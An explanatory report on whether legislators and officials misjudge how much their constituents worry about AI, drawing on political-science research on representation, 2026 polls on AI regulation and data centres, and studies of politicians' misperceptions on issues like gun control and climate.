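# Do policymakers misjudge how much their constituents worry about AI?

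## What would it mean for a policymaker to misjudge constituents' worry about AI?

Political representation depends in part on whether officials know what the people they represent think. For more than sixty years, political scientists have tested that knowledge by comparing officials' beliefs about public opinion with surveys of the public, on issues from civil rights to gun control. Many people tell pollsters that they worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and legislatures are considering laws to regulate it. Officials who want to follow public opinion on those laws can only act on what they believe that opinion to be. No study appears to have asked legislators how many of their own constituents worry about AI and then checked the answers against polls, so the concepts and methods for assessing their accuracy come from research on other issues.

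The political scientist Lewis Dexter wrote in 1957 that a congressman "represents his image of the district" (quoted in *The View from the Hill*). Miller and Stokes (1963) gave this idea its standard statement in *Constituency Influence in Congress*. After the 1958 congressional election, they interviewed members of the US House of Representatives, the members' defeated opponents and a sample of constituents in 116 districts. They described two ways a district's opinion can reach a member's vote. Voters may elect someone who already shares their views and serves them by following his own convictions. Or the member may vote as he thinks the district wants in order to win re-election, and for that his perception has to be "at least tolerably accurate".

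Policymakers' estimates of how much their constituents worry about AI are second-order beliefs, which *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) defines as "beliefs about the beliefs of others". They are separate from policymakers' own views of how dangerous AI is. A senator could judge the danger correctly and still misjudge how many people in her state are worried.

### Four things to get wrong

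"Worry about AI" bundles together several facts about voters, and an official can know one of them and miss the next.

The simplest is how many constituents are worried. This is a share, such as 70%, and a poll can measure it directly.

A policymaker can know how many constituents view AI negatively and still misjudge how strongly they feel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and found that similar numbers were "somewhat negative" and "very negative" about AI. An official who treats the two groups as one would miss this difference in intensity, which may determine who calls the office or attends a meeting.

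Constituents who worry more about AI are more likely to want it regulated, but worry is an imperfect guide to demand for regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who were very negative about AI thought government had done too little to regulate it, but so did 43% of those who were very positive. The link also varies by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put the share who were more concerned than excited at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, while Annenberg found that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought government had done too little. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people different questions, but a legislator who assumed that equal worry meant equal demand for rules would probably misread one party or the other.

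Finally, policymakers can misjudge salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Constituents may worry about AI and want it regulated, but still choose their representative based on the price of groceries. In *Inequality in the Public Priority Perceptions of Elected Representatives*, Sevenans, Soontjens and Walgrave distinguish between positions, which are the policies citizens prefer, and priorities, which are the issues they want dealt with first. They point out that a government could match its citizens' positions perfectly on issues nobody cares about while ignoring the issues people do care about. According to *Revisiting Elite Perceptions as Mediator of Elite Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, politicians in three different political systems were much more likely to act on issues they believed citizens cared about. A legislator might therefore estimate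 constituents' worry perfectly and still do nothing about AI, believing, rightly or wrongly, that no one will vote on it.

### Misjudging voters and disregarding them

A vote against constituents' wishes does not show that the legislator misjudged those wishes. The legislator may know exactly what constituents want and still vote the other way out of conviction, party loyalty or an obligation to someone else.

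Miller and Stokes offer a way to distinguish misjudging a district from disregarding it. In each of their routes from district opinion to a member's vote, district opinion must first shape the member's perception of it (or match the member's own attitude), and that perception or attitude must then govern the vote. A member who perceives district opinion wrongly is misjudging it, while one who perceives it correctly but ignores it when voting is disregarding the district.

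In their data, the problem lay mostly in the earlier step, members' perceptions of what their districts thought. The correlation between a district's views and its member's perception of them (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.63 on civil rights, but only 0.17 on social welfare and 0.19 on American involvement abroad. Members' votes followed fairly closely from their own views and perceptions taken together, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. The exception was members who tended to take the administration's advice on foreign policy whatever they or their districts thought. For them the correlation fell to 0.2, so better information about their districts would have changed little.

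Miller and Stokes attribute the good match between legislators' perceptions and constituents' views on civil rights to how charged and polarised the issue was. According to Pew's figures, worry about AI barely differs by party. That is a reason, though a weak one, to suspect that legislators find this worry harder to judge than opinion on civil rights.

Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues argue in *Inaccurate Politicians* that even politicians who mean to defy voters need to know their views, since otherwise they cannot explain the decision to them or limit the damage. By this argument, misjudging constituents' worry matters even if representatives should use their own judgement, as Edmund Burke believed.

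Misjudging constituents' worry can be hard to distinguish from disregarding it, especially when the question is how much an issue matters to them. The political scientist Chris Butler, in *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?*, describes a survey of more than 850 politicians in four countries. They could usually tell which of two issues mattered more to voters. But when they knew that voters disagreed with them, they were more inclined to play down how much the issue mattered to those voters. Butler's example is the British Liberal Democrats, who in 2010 abandoned a pledge not to raise university tuition fees. Many of those involved knew the decision was unpopular but believed that voters would end up judging the party on matters like the economy. They had read opinion correctly, and this convenient belief made it easier to disregard. A legislator who opposes AI regulation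 could likewise recognize that most constituents want it but assume that none of them will remember the issue when they vote.

### Whose beliefs, about which public

Policymakers include legislators, whether in Congress, a state legislature or a parliament abroad, and their senior staff. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), which draws on interviews with eighteen senior staffers, describes their roles in a congressional office. The chief of staff runs the office, and the legislative director advises the member on votes and manages the aides who draft bills. Much of what a member hears about the district comes through senior staff, so Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed them directly about constituents' opinions and found that they also misestimated those opinions. City and county officials count too, since they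 make decisions such as whether a data centre may be built.

It is harder to decide which unelected people count as policymakers. The researchers Furnas and LaPira, quoted in Society Today's *Egocentrism in politics*, use the term "unelected political elites" to cover both public servants with authority over policy and lobbyists, pundits and think-tank staff outside government. Only the public servants make policy in the ordinary sense, though lobbyists may be a source of policymakers' errors.

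A regulator has no district, so the relevant public is the whole country. For a legislator, "constituents" can mean everyone living in the district, those who vote, or those who vote for the legislator's party. An estimate that is badly wrong for the district may be nearly right for the party's supporters, so researchers have to say which group they mean. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked American state politicians about all residents, in a question that began "What percent of the people living in your district" and then listed policy statements those people might support. Walgrave and colleagues asked politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany about the general public of their country or region, and asked the same politicians, along with a group in Switzerland, about their own party's voters.

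### Checking the answer

In both studies, researchers asked officials to estimate a percentage, then calculated the difference between the estimate and the true percentage. The questions for officials and the public have to match in wording, because the share of people who are "concerned" about AI may differ a good deal from the share who think it "dangerous". Broockman and Skovron therefore copied their statements almost exactly from a national survey of 56,200 people carried out in the same year. Walgrave and colleagues put the same proposals to politicians and to at least 1,000 citizens per country at about the same time, a design known as a paired survey. The politicians answered in person on a computer an interviewer brought, which kept staff from filling in the form.

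This works well for the number of worried people and the number who want regulation, but salience is harder to measure this way. If a politician guesses that voters rate AI "9 out of 10" for importance, nobody can be sure that the politician and the voters mean the same thing by a nine. Butler and his co-authors avoided this problem by asking politicians what share of people would express any opinion at all on an issue. People are more likely to have opinions on things that matter to them, so that share is an indirect measure of importance.

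The true percentage is also hard to measure. A national poll of 1,000 people includes, on average, two or three from each of the 435 congressional districts. Miller and Stokes interviewed fewer than 2,000 constituents across 116 districts, about 17 in each. That was adequate for finding patterns across many districts, but they estimated that measuring opinion in any single district would take several hundred interviews, which would make the total cost extremely high. G. Elliott Morris, who writes the polling newsletter *Strength In Numbers*, estimates that polling every House district today would cost between $5 million and $10 million.

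Such polls on AI exist for a few places. AIPI's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026), a January 2026 poll by an advocacy institute, surveyed between 248 and 300 likely voters in each of ten House districts. The margin of error in each district is about six points, before accounting for weighting. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports surveys on AI regulation in 11 states and 28 congressional districts, all electorally competitive. Most legislators represent places that neither poll covers.

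### Estimating opinion in one district

Researchers fill the gap with a district opinion estimate, which combines national survey data with local population data. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) calls multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) the most popular approach to this problem. Democracy Fund + UCLA Nationscape's *Nationscape Insights* (2021) describes the steps for one very large American survey.

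The researchers use the whole national sample to model how answers vary by district and by age, education, race, party and other characteristics. They then estimate from the model how each type of person in each district would answer. If the survey reached only a handful of, say, young Black women with degrees in one district, the estimate relies on answers from similar women elsewhere. Finally, they weight the estimates by how many people of each type live in the district, using census figures.

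Suppose a model divides people into only two types, graduates and non-graduates, and estimates that 64% of graduates and 74% of non-graduates are worried about AI. If graduates make up 40% of a district, the district estimate is 0.40 × 64% + 0.60 × 74% = 70%. Nationscape's model uses eight characteristics, which combine into 19,440 possible types of people.

The accuracy of the result depends on two assumptions, both of which Democracy Fund + UCLA Nationscape state: that the model captures how opinion differs between districts, and that the researchers have weighted by the right characteristics. Either could fail for AI. If a town is fighting over a new data centre, or its largest employer has just replaced its clerks with software, worry there may be well above what the residents' age and education would suggest, and a small local sample will raise the estimate only part of the way to the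 true level. Broockman and Skovron guard against such errors by drawing conclusions from averages over many districts rather than from the figure for any one district.

Another limit on measuring the four things above is that researchers usually model one question at a time. If 70% of a district is worried and 65% wants regulation, you can't tell from those figures how many people are worried and also want regulation. Estimating that overlap takes a more demanding model of the kind *Multivariate MRP* develops.

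### Three measures of error

If five officials guess 40%, 55%, 60%, 75% and 80% for the district where 70% are worried, their errors are −30, −15, −10, +5 and +10 percentage points.

The signed error is the estimate minus the true share. The mean guess here is 62, so the signed error averages −8, and as a group these officials underestimate the share. Some of that underestimate might come from rescaling, the tendency of uncertain people to pull any estimate towards the middle. The absolute error ignores direction, and it averages 14. Someone who picked numbers at random between 0 and 100 would miss a true share of 70% by 29 points on average, so these five know something about their district. A majority error means putting the majority on the wrong side, and only the official who guessed 40 makes one.

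Other sets of guesses show how far the measures can come apart.

| True share worried | Five guesses | Average signed error | Average absolute error | Majority errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40, 55, 60, 75, 80 | −8 | 14 | 1 of 5 |
| 70% | 45, 60, 70, 80, 95 | 0 | 14 | 1 of 5 |
| 70% | 55, 55, 60, 60, 60 | −12 | 12 | 0 of 5 |
| 52% | 47, 48, 48, 49, 49 | −3.8 | 3.8 | 5 of 5 |

The officials in the second row are individually just as far off as those in the first, but their errors average to zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Those in the third row all underestimate worry but still know that most of the district is worried. In the last row, every guess is within five points of the truth, but every official is wrong about whether most of the district is worried.

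The right measure depends on the claim being tested. Showing that policymakers underestimate worry about AI requires signed error, because a large absolute error could also come from overestimates. For a yes-or-no vote, identifying the majority correctly may be all that matters, and Walgrave and colleagues suspect that politicians mostly think in terms of majorities. In their data, estimates that got the majority wrong also tended to be further off, missing by 33 points on average, compared with 11 for those that got it right. They count a guess of exactly 50% as correct, which makes the politicians look slightly more accurate.

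Correlations of the kind Miller and Stokes reported measure whether officials from more worried districts give higher estimates than officials from less worried ones. The correlation would be perfect even if every legislator guessed 20 points too low. Broockman and Skovron found something close to this on other issues, where politicians' perceptions tracked district opinion well but were almost always too far to the right.

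## How worried are Americans about AI, and do they vote on it?

In surveys from 2026, about four in ten to nearly two-thirds of Americans were negative or worried about AI, depending on the question. When voters are asked to name the single most important issue, about one in a hundred picks AI.

### How many people are worried

The most detailed figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers the February–March survey described above and a second survey of 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19. The second survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Of its respondents, 1,241 had also answered the first, so the researchers could see whether individuals had changed their minds.

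Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. In the summer, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% expected a positive one, 35% expected an equal mix and 8% were unsure. When asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68% said too little. Only 8% said too much, and the figure was almost the same for Democrats and Republicans.

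*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,554 adults on July 6–12, in which 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC), 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and most wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

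These results don't contradict each other, because people can think AI is moving too fast without expecting it to harm the country overall. But whether a legislator has misjudged the public depends on the survey question. A guess that 40% of the public is worried would be almost exactly right on Annenberg's question about national impact and 24 points too low on AP-NORC's question about pace. A legislator makes a majority error by believing that most people expect AI to do more harm than good, or that most people are satisfied with current regulation.

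Opinion also depends on the effect of AI in question. In the summer survey, 69% expected a negative impact on personal privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. In the spring, 57% expected a positive impact on medical research. The only question in either survey that used the word "worried" was about losing one's own job or hours to AI. In the spring, 29% of adults were very or somewhat worried about that. Among people in work, 41% were, according to Annenberg's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

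Democrats and Republicans differ little on how harmful they expect AI to be, and more on what government should do. In the summer, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, while 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought government had done too little. A Republican legislator who assumed that Republican voters opposed further regulation would still be wrong about most of them.

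Annenberg breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI, but not by whether people vote. In the summer, 47% of people under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Older Americans vote at higher rates, especially in midterms, so voters are probably a little less pessimistic than the public as a whole. The two age groups barely differed on regulation, at 74% and 70%, so counting only voters would probably change that result little.

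Neither main measure changed by more than chance could explain in the four months between the surveys. The share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, and the share wanting more regulation went from 65% to 68%. But a September AP-NORC poll, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), showed that Americans had become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the past year.

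### Opposition to data centres is a different attitude

In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to "the construction of new data centers in your area" did rise sharply, from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Data centres are the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39% to 54%. It rose by 12.5 points among people who answered both surveys, so the change did not come from interviewing different people.

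Pessimism about AI's national impact did not rise over the same period, though a politician could easily mistake the growing opposition to data centres for rising alarm about AI. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than people who never used it to expect a negative impact (29% against 54%), but the two groups opposed local data centres almost equally (60% and 64%).

Electricity prices are a large part of why residents oppose data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of polls and local votes, cites an October survey in which higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres, at 23%. Harm from AI and strain on the power grid tied for second, at 15% each. An official who hears from angry residents at a zoning meeting may therefore learn much more about their concerns over power bills than about their views on AI.

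The level of opposition also depends on the question. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Annenberg's summer figure was lower, perhaps because its survey offered "neither" as an answer, which a quarter of respondents chose. Among those who took a side, about four in five were opposed.

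### How much AI counts when people vote

Worry about AI looks large when people rate issues one at a time. In Pew's July survey, 49% were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 44% for people being unable to find work, 54% for electricity prices and 56% for gas prices. But voters most wanted congressional candidates to talk about the economy, by a wide margin, and many of them specifically mentioned prices.

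The gap appears because people can call any number of issues very concerning but can pick only one as the most important. From May 5 to 14, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts to pick "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority". AI got 1%, or 2% including second choices. Inflation and the cost of living got 16%, government corruption 15% and threats to democracy 12%. The question was about priorities for Congress, so it does not directly measure what decides people's votes.

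Two other pollsters got the same figure. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of respondents picked AI first from a list of 16 issues, and 4% picked it first or second. After the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal called AI "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Navigator is a progressive project and Echelon was founded by Republican pollsters, so partisan slant is unlikely to explain why they agree.

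Still, a score of 1% is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. Taxes and education also got 1% of first choices in both the Navigator and Echelon surveys, and few politicians would conclude that voters don't care about either. When a few issues take most of the first choices, the question doesn't distinguish an issue that many voters rank fourth from one they never think about.

Surveys of people voting in November let them credit several issues at once, including AI. In NBC's exit poll, according to Lundry, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported on a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, in which roughly one in four called AI data centres crucial. Asked in the same survey for the most important issue facing the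 country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, PBS News reported.

An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much the question format can matter. On October 29, the firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence.

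Because respondents were randomly assigned to a question format, the 24-point gap almost certainly comes from the format. The direct version gave nearly the same result as NBC's exit poll, so NBC's figure would probably have been lower if the poll had first asked voters whether the issue mattered at all. The two-step version could understate the issue's influence, since someone mildly influenced by it may answer no.

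| Poll | What people were asked to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | Top priority for Congress | 1% chose AI |
| Echelon Insights, June | First choice from a list of issues | 1% chose AI |
| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in their vote | 3% chose data centres |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Importance of AI data centres to their vote | About 25% said "crucial" |
| TrueDot, two-step version | Whether data centres influenced their vote, then how much | 33% reported influence |
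| NBC exit poll, November | Importance of AI and data centres to their vote | 56% said crucial or major |
| TrueDot, direct version | How much data centres influenced their vote | 57% said a lot or some |

In this table, AI seems to matter little to voters when they have to choose one issue, but to matter to most of them when they can choose several. Most of the larger figures are about data centres, so they probably overstate how much other worries about AI, such as privacy or children's safety, affect votes.

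### Why widespread worry moves few votes

A vote is one choice covering many issues. A voter who prefers one candidate on living costs and the other on AI, but cares much more about living costs, will choose the first candidate even if they are sincerely worried about AI. If millions of people are in this position, most of the electorate can worry about AI while the issue changes very few votes.

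People who worry about AI also can't vote on that worry if the candidates seem to offer the same thing. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than President Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%.

Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). This could mean that the issue had little influence on voters, or, as Christian Britschgi suggests in the article, that Democrats had less to gain from attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. The advertising pattern alone can't show which explanation is right, since the candidates who ran those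 ads may have differed in other ways.

Party loyalty also limits the effect. According to Lundry, 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats in CBS's exit poll opposed a data centre in their community. Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Party loyalty also makes figures from individual races hard to interpret. In Ohio's Senate election, opponents of local data centres voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown (CBS News, 2026), but many of them were probably Democrats already, so the result does not show that the issue won Brown votes.

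Polls may record some worry about AI as worry about something else, such as the cost of living. An NBC poll in October found that 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue, and commentators cited the figure to argue that the issue had been exaggerated. Britschgi replied that voters objected to data centres mainly because of electricity prices, and that the largest group in the same poll had named the cost of living as its top concern. Lundry also thinks data centres became a target because voters could see them and vote against them, but concludes that the election was about affordability and not AI. The two agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether to count concern over electricity prices as concern about AI. Britschgi's argument holds for power bills, but not for every worry about AI.

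Local ballot measures avoid most of these complications because voters decide a single subject, without candidates or party labels. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of 47 such measures on November 3, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. The margins would probably be smaller elsewhere, since these were mostly places where data centres were already contentious enough to reach the ballot. Still, the results show how differently people can vote on an issue when they don't have to weigh it against everything else.

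Even 3% could matter in a close race. If all of those voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by six points. The real effect would be smaller, since many would have backed the same candidate anyway. Voters who didn't choose a candidate because of AI may still want something done about it. Mills reported that respondents to Cygnal's post-election poll put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

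### How firm these opinions are

People's answers to Annenberg's questions were moderately stable between spring and summer. The correlation between the same person's answers was 0.64 for AI's national impact and 0.66 for how often they said they used AI, so views of AI's impact were about as steady as reports of people's own behaviour. The correlation was 0.55 for data centres, an issue on which opinion was shifting quickly.

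More people are unsure about regulation when questions come closer to an actual policy. Only about 1% of people were unsure whether government had done too little. But when Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, 33% were unsure, while 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. The 52% is weak evidence of support for preemption, under which a federal law would override state AI laws, because someone can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to undo laws that states have already passed.

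AI looks far more partisan when survey questions name politicians. In the spring survey, the parties were 24 points apart on whether government had done too little. They were 65 points apart on whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump (73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would), though this was the smallest partisan gap among the policy areas in that survey. The second question is largely about Trump and Harris, so the gap doesn't show that the parties want different rules, but it does suggest that agreement on AI could weaken if one party's leaders made regulation their cause.

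Competition with China is an obvious trade-off to test, since regulation might slow American companies. In the spring, Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China". Only 5% expected a positive impact, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% were unsure. The negative answers are hard to interpret. Some people may have expected the United States to fall behind, others a more dangerous rivalry, and Annenberg's press release said the question was about relations between the two countries. The question also didn't ask people to choose between regulation and staying ahead. A legislator therefore can't use it to predict how many supporters of regulation would change their minds if told that regulation would help China.

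Voters oppose data centres more when the question places them closer to home. Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about them in three ways, according to Lundry. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A company and its opponents could therefore truthfully report very different results from the same poll. The vote for restriction also averaged 76% on ballot measures that used the words "data center", compared with 64% on those that did not. The measures proposed different things, though, so wording may explain only part of that difference.

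The choice of question matters even more when whoever pays for a poll has a stake in the result. OpenAI, which depends on data centres, paid for the TrueDot survey, in which the subject ranked 14th of 15 issues. Climate Power, a group that campaigns on climate and energy, publicized a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). A campaign manager who saw only one of these polls might drop the subject or build an advertising campaign around it, depending on which poll it was.

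Both polls could be accurate, because a party can have a large lead on an issue that few voters put first. OpenAI's interest is a reason to look for outside confirmation, and TrueDot's 3% matches what NBC found that October. Sponsorship also doesn't easily explain the result of TrueDot's wording experiment, since both halves of the sample answered the same sponsor's survey. Climate Power's figure is harder to confirm. The nearest independent result is Pew's finding that half of adults agreed with neither party on AI, but Pew ran that survey four months earlier and asked about AI policy in general.

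Results for small groups within a survey call for caution even when the pollster has no stake in the outcome. Annenberg's press release said 72% of independents in the spring thought government had done too little, but its full table of results gives 61%. The table combines independents with people who didn't state a party, which may account for the difference. That combined group has only 162 people and a margin of error of roughly ten points, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what independents think.

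### How much opinion varies between districts

Because the parties are fairly close on AI, opinion probably varies less between districts than it does on more partisan issues. The Annenberg figures give a rough estimate of the difference if each group holds the same views locally as it does nationally. In a district that is 60% Democratic, 30% Republican and 10% independent, 72% of people would think government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% if the Democratic and Republican shares were reversed. The share expecting AI to have a negative national impact would differ by less than two points.

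A seven-point difference barely exceeds the margin of error in the few polls of individual House districts described earlier. The calculation accounts only for party, so it would miss the effects of a dominant local employer or an unusually young population. Still, it suggests that legislators who knew only the national figure could estimate support for regulation fairly well in most districts.

Views on data centres also varied little. According to Lundry, the AP Voter Poll found majorities in both Republican and Democratic states opposed to having one in their community, and CBS's exit poll found the same in urban, suburban and rural areas. Local votes varied more, from 88% for restriction in Morgan County, Illinois, to the one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota. Only 430 people voted in Harwood, and about three-quarters of them rejected a plan to require an outside review and a public hearing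 for big industrial projects. The measure didn't refer to data centres, so its defeat may reflect what was on the ballot as much as an unusual local view of AI.

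## How accurately do politicians judge public opinion on other issues?

A legislator who knew the national figures on AI could probably judge most districts fairly well, but on other issues politicians often have only a rough idea of what the public thinks, even when polls are plentiful. In a comparison across several countries, politicians' estimates of public support were off by about 18 percentage points on average, and they misidentified the majority's position 29% of the time. Politicians also tend to overestimate how conservative voters are.

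### State politicians in the United States

In 2012 and 2014, Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates for state legislatures, including incumbents. They collected 3,765 responses containing 11,803 estimates of opinion in the candidates' own districts. In 2014, about one in five of the candidates they contacted replied, and the districts of those who did had voted much like the rest in presidential elections.

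On average, politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were on all nine issues. The first six proposals in the table below are liberal and the last three are conservative, so this error appears as a minus sign on the first six and a plus sign on the last three. The healthcare and welfare figures come from the 2012 survey and the rest from 2014.

| Proposal | True support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Average signed error | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
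|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 | −2 | −15 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 | −13 | −26 |
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 | −32 | −42 |
| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 | −6 | −13 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −9 | −6 | −15 |
| Universal healthcare | 57% | 43% | −13 | −7 | −21 |
| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +12 | +8 | +18 |
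| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | +4 | −3 | +13 |
| Abolish all federal welfare programmes | 9% | 32% | +22 | +16 | +30 |

The largest error was on background checks. Broockman and Skovron estimated that more than 70% of people supported them in every state legislative district, so any politician who guessed below 50% wrongly thought supporters were a minority.

The 2012 figures are less reliable. The figure for public support for universal healthcare came from a survey four years older, whose question added the words "even if it means raising taxes". That probably lowered the measured support and made politicians look more accurate than they were. In the two largest errors in the table, on background checks and welfare, politicians' estimates were also too close to the middle of the scale, as rescaling would produce.

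Republicans overestimated their districts' conservatism by more than Democrats did on every issue. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican thought residents opposed it by nearly three to one. But Democrats also overestimated conservatism on eight of the nine issues, so they underestimated support for their own party's positions. Projecting their own views onto constituents would have led Democrats to make the opposite error, so projection can't be the whole explanation.

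In a few districts, both the Democratic and the Republican candidate answered. Republicans there underestimated support for same-sex marriage by 10 points, while Democrats' estimates were about right. Republicans underestimated support for background checks by 39 points and Democrats by 28. Because these candidates were describing the same residents, at least one of them must be wrong when their estimates differ, even if the polls measured opinion in that district badly. The comparison can't show which party was closer to the truth, so Broockman and Skovron rely on other national polls for that. Those polls gave similar results to the survey they used, which suggests that the Democrats were closer.

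Politicians with the most reason to know their voters did little better. In districts where Barack Obama had won between 45% and 55% of the vote, candidates underestimated support for background checks by 32 points, as did incumbents across all districts. In case politicians were thinking only of people who vote, Broockman and Skovron also compared the estimates with the views of people whom official records showed had voted in 2014, and the error on background checks was 37 points. The errors were about as large in the states with the most professional legislatures, where members' offices and campaigns are more like those of Congress. This is some reason to expect similar errors in Congress, though Broockman and Skovron call that an open question.

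### Politicians compared with ordinary citizens

A miss of 18 points is hard to judge without knowing how well others would do. Walgrave and colleagues compared politicians with ordinary citizens and with random guessing. Between March 2018 and September 2019, they interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Each politician judged public opinion on eight or nine proposals about prominent issues of the day. The results for the general public come from 488 politicians, none of them Swiss.

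| | Average absolute error | Majority errors out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 17.6 points | 2.3 |
| Citizens | 20.9 points | 2.7 |
| Random guessing | 29 to 32 points, depending on the country | 4 |

Politicians know something about public opinion, but only slightly more than the people they represent. Where the software recorded timings, they spent nearly half a minute on each proposal, so they were not rushing.

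When the politicians misjudged which side the majority was on, 70% of their errors came on proposals where at least 60% of citizens with an opinion were on the same side. About a fifth of the politicians did no better than chance.

Politicians' estimates of support among their own party's voters were off by about 20 points on average, slightly more than their estimates for the general public. Those who misjudged the general public also tended to misjudge their own voters, so they weren't giving up accuracy about the public to know their own voters better.

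Only 17% of the politicians approached in Canada and 15% in Germany took part, compared with about three-quarters in Belgium and Switzerland. If the politicians who agreed to take part had been unusually well or badly informed, the results should differ between countries with high and low participation. But the average number of majority errors was between 2.2 and 2.4 in every country.

Politicians identified the majority correctly about seven times in ten, so one could also give the same results a more favorable reading. Walgrave and colleagues concede that politicians may check the polls before an important vote and do better then. They doubt that this solves the problem, because the issues they chose were already prominent and good information about them was probably available. Checking polls would help even less with a state bill on AI, for which there may be no local poll.

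The same interviews show that politicians outside the United States also overestimate how conservative voters are. When each politician's estimates were averaged, 81% of the politicians had overestimated voters' conservatism. The share ranged from 64% in French-speaking Belgium to 92% in Canada, and the overestimation was strongest on pensions and retirement. Unlike in the United States, politicians on the right did not consistently overestimate more than those on the left. Politicians did not overestimate conservatism everywhere on immigration. Belgian and Swiss politicians thought the public more conservative on it than it was, but Canadian and German politicians thought it more liberal.

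Politicians can also underestimate near-unanimous agreement on a question with no obvious left or right side. In 2025, Walgrave, Sevenans and colleagues, in *POLPOP*, asked Flemish politicians what share of citizens thought it important to live in a democratically governed country. The average guess was 80%, but 94% of citizens said it was important. When the true share is that high, almost any error has to be an underestimate, so the result is weak evidence of a general tendency to underestimate.

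### Climate policy

Climate change is the closely studied issue that most resembles AI. Many people are concerned about it, it rarely ranks high among voters' priorities, and powerful businesses oppose regulation. Mildenberger and Tingley ran six surveys in the United States and China between 2014 and 2016 and found that people in both countries underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed global warming was happening. Those who doubted it gave lower estimates than those who believed it, but even the American believers guessed too low.

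Experts' estimates also followed their own opinions. Mildenberger and Tingley asked 1,054 scholars of international relations whether the United States would keep to its 2014 climate agreement with China, and what share of Americans thought it would. Scholars who expected their country to comply gave higher estimates of that share than those who did not. In a separate survey of just over 100 congressional staff, even those who wanted carbon dioxide regulated underestimated how many Americans agreed with them.

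Mildenberger and Tingley also asked people to write down the reasons someone else might give for believing or doubting that the climate was changing. Believers and doubters gave very similar answers. It seems people can understand why others hold a view and still misjudge how many hold it. A legislator who can list constituents' worries about AI may likewise not know how common those worries are.

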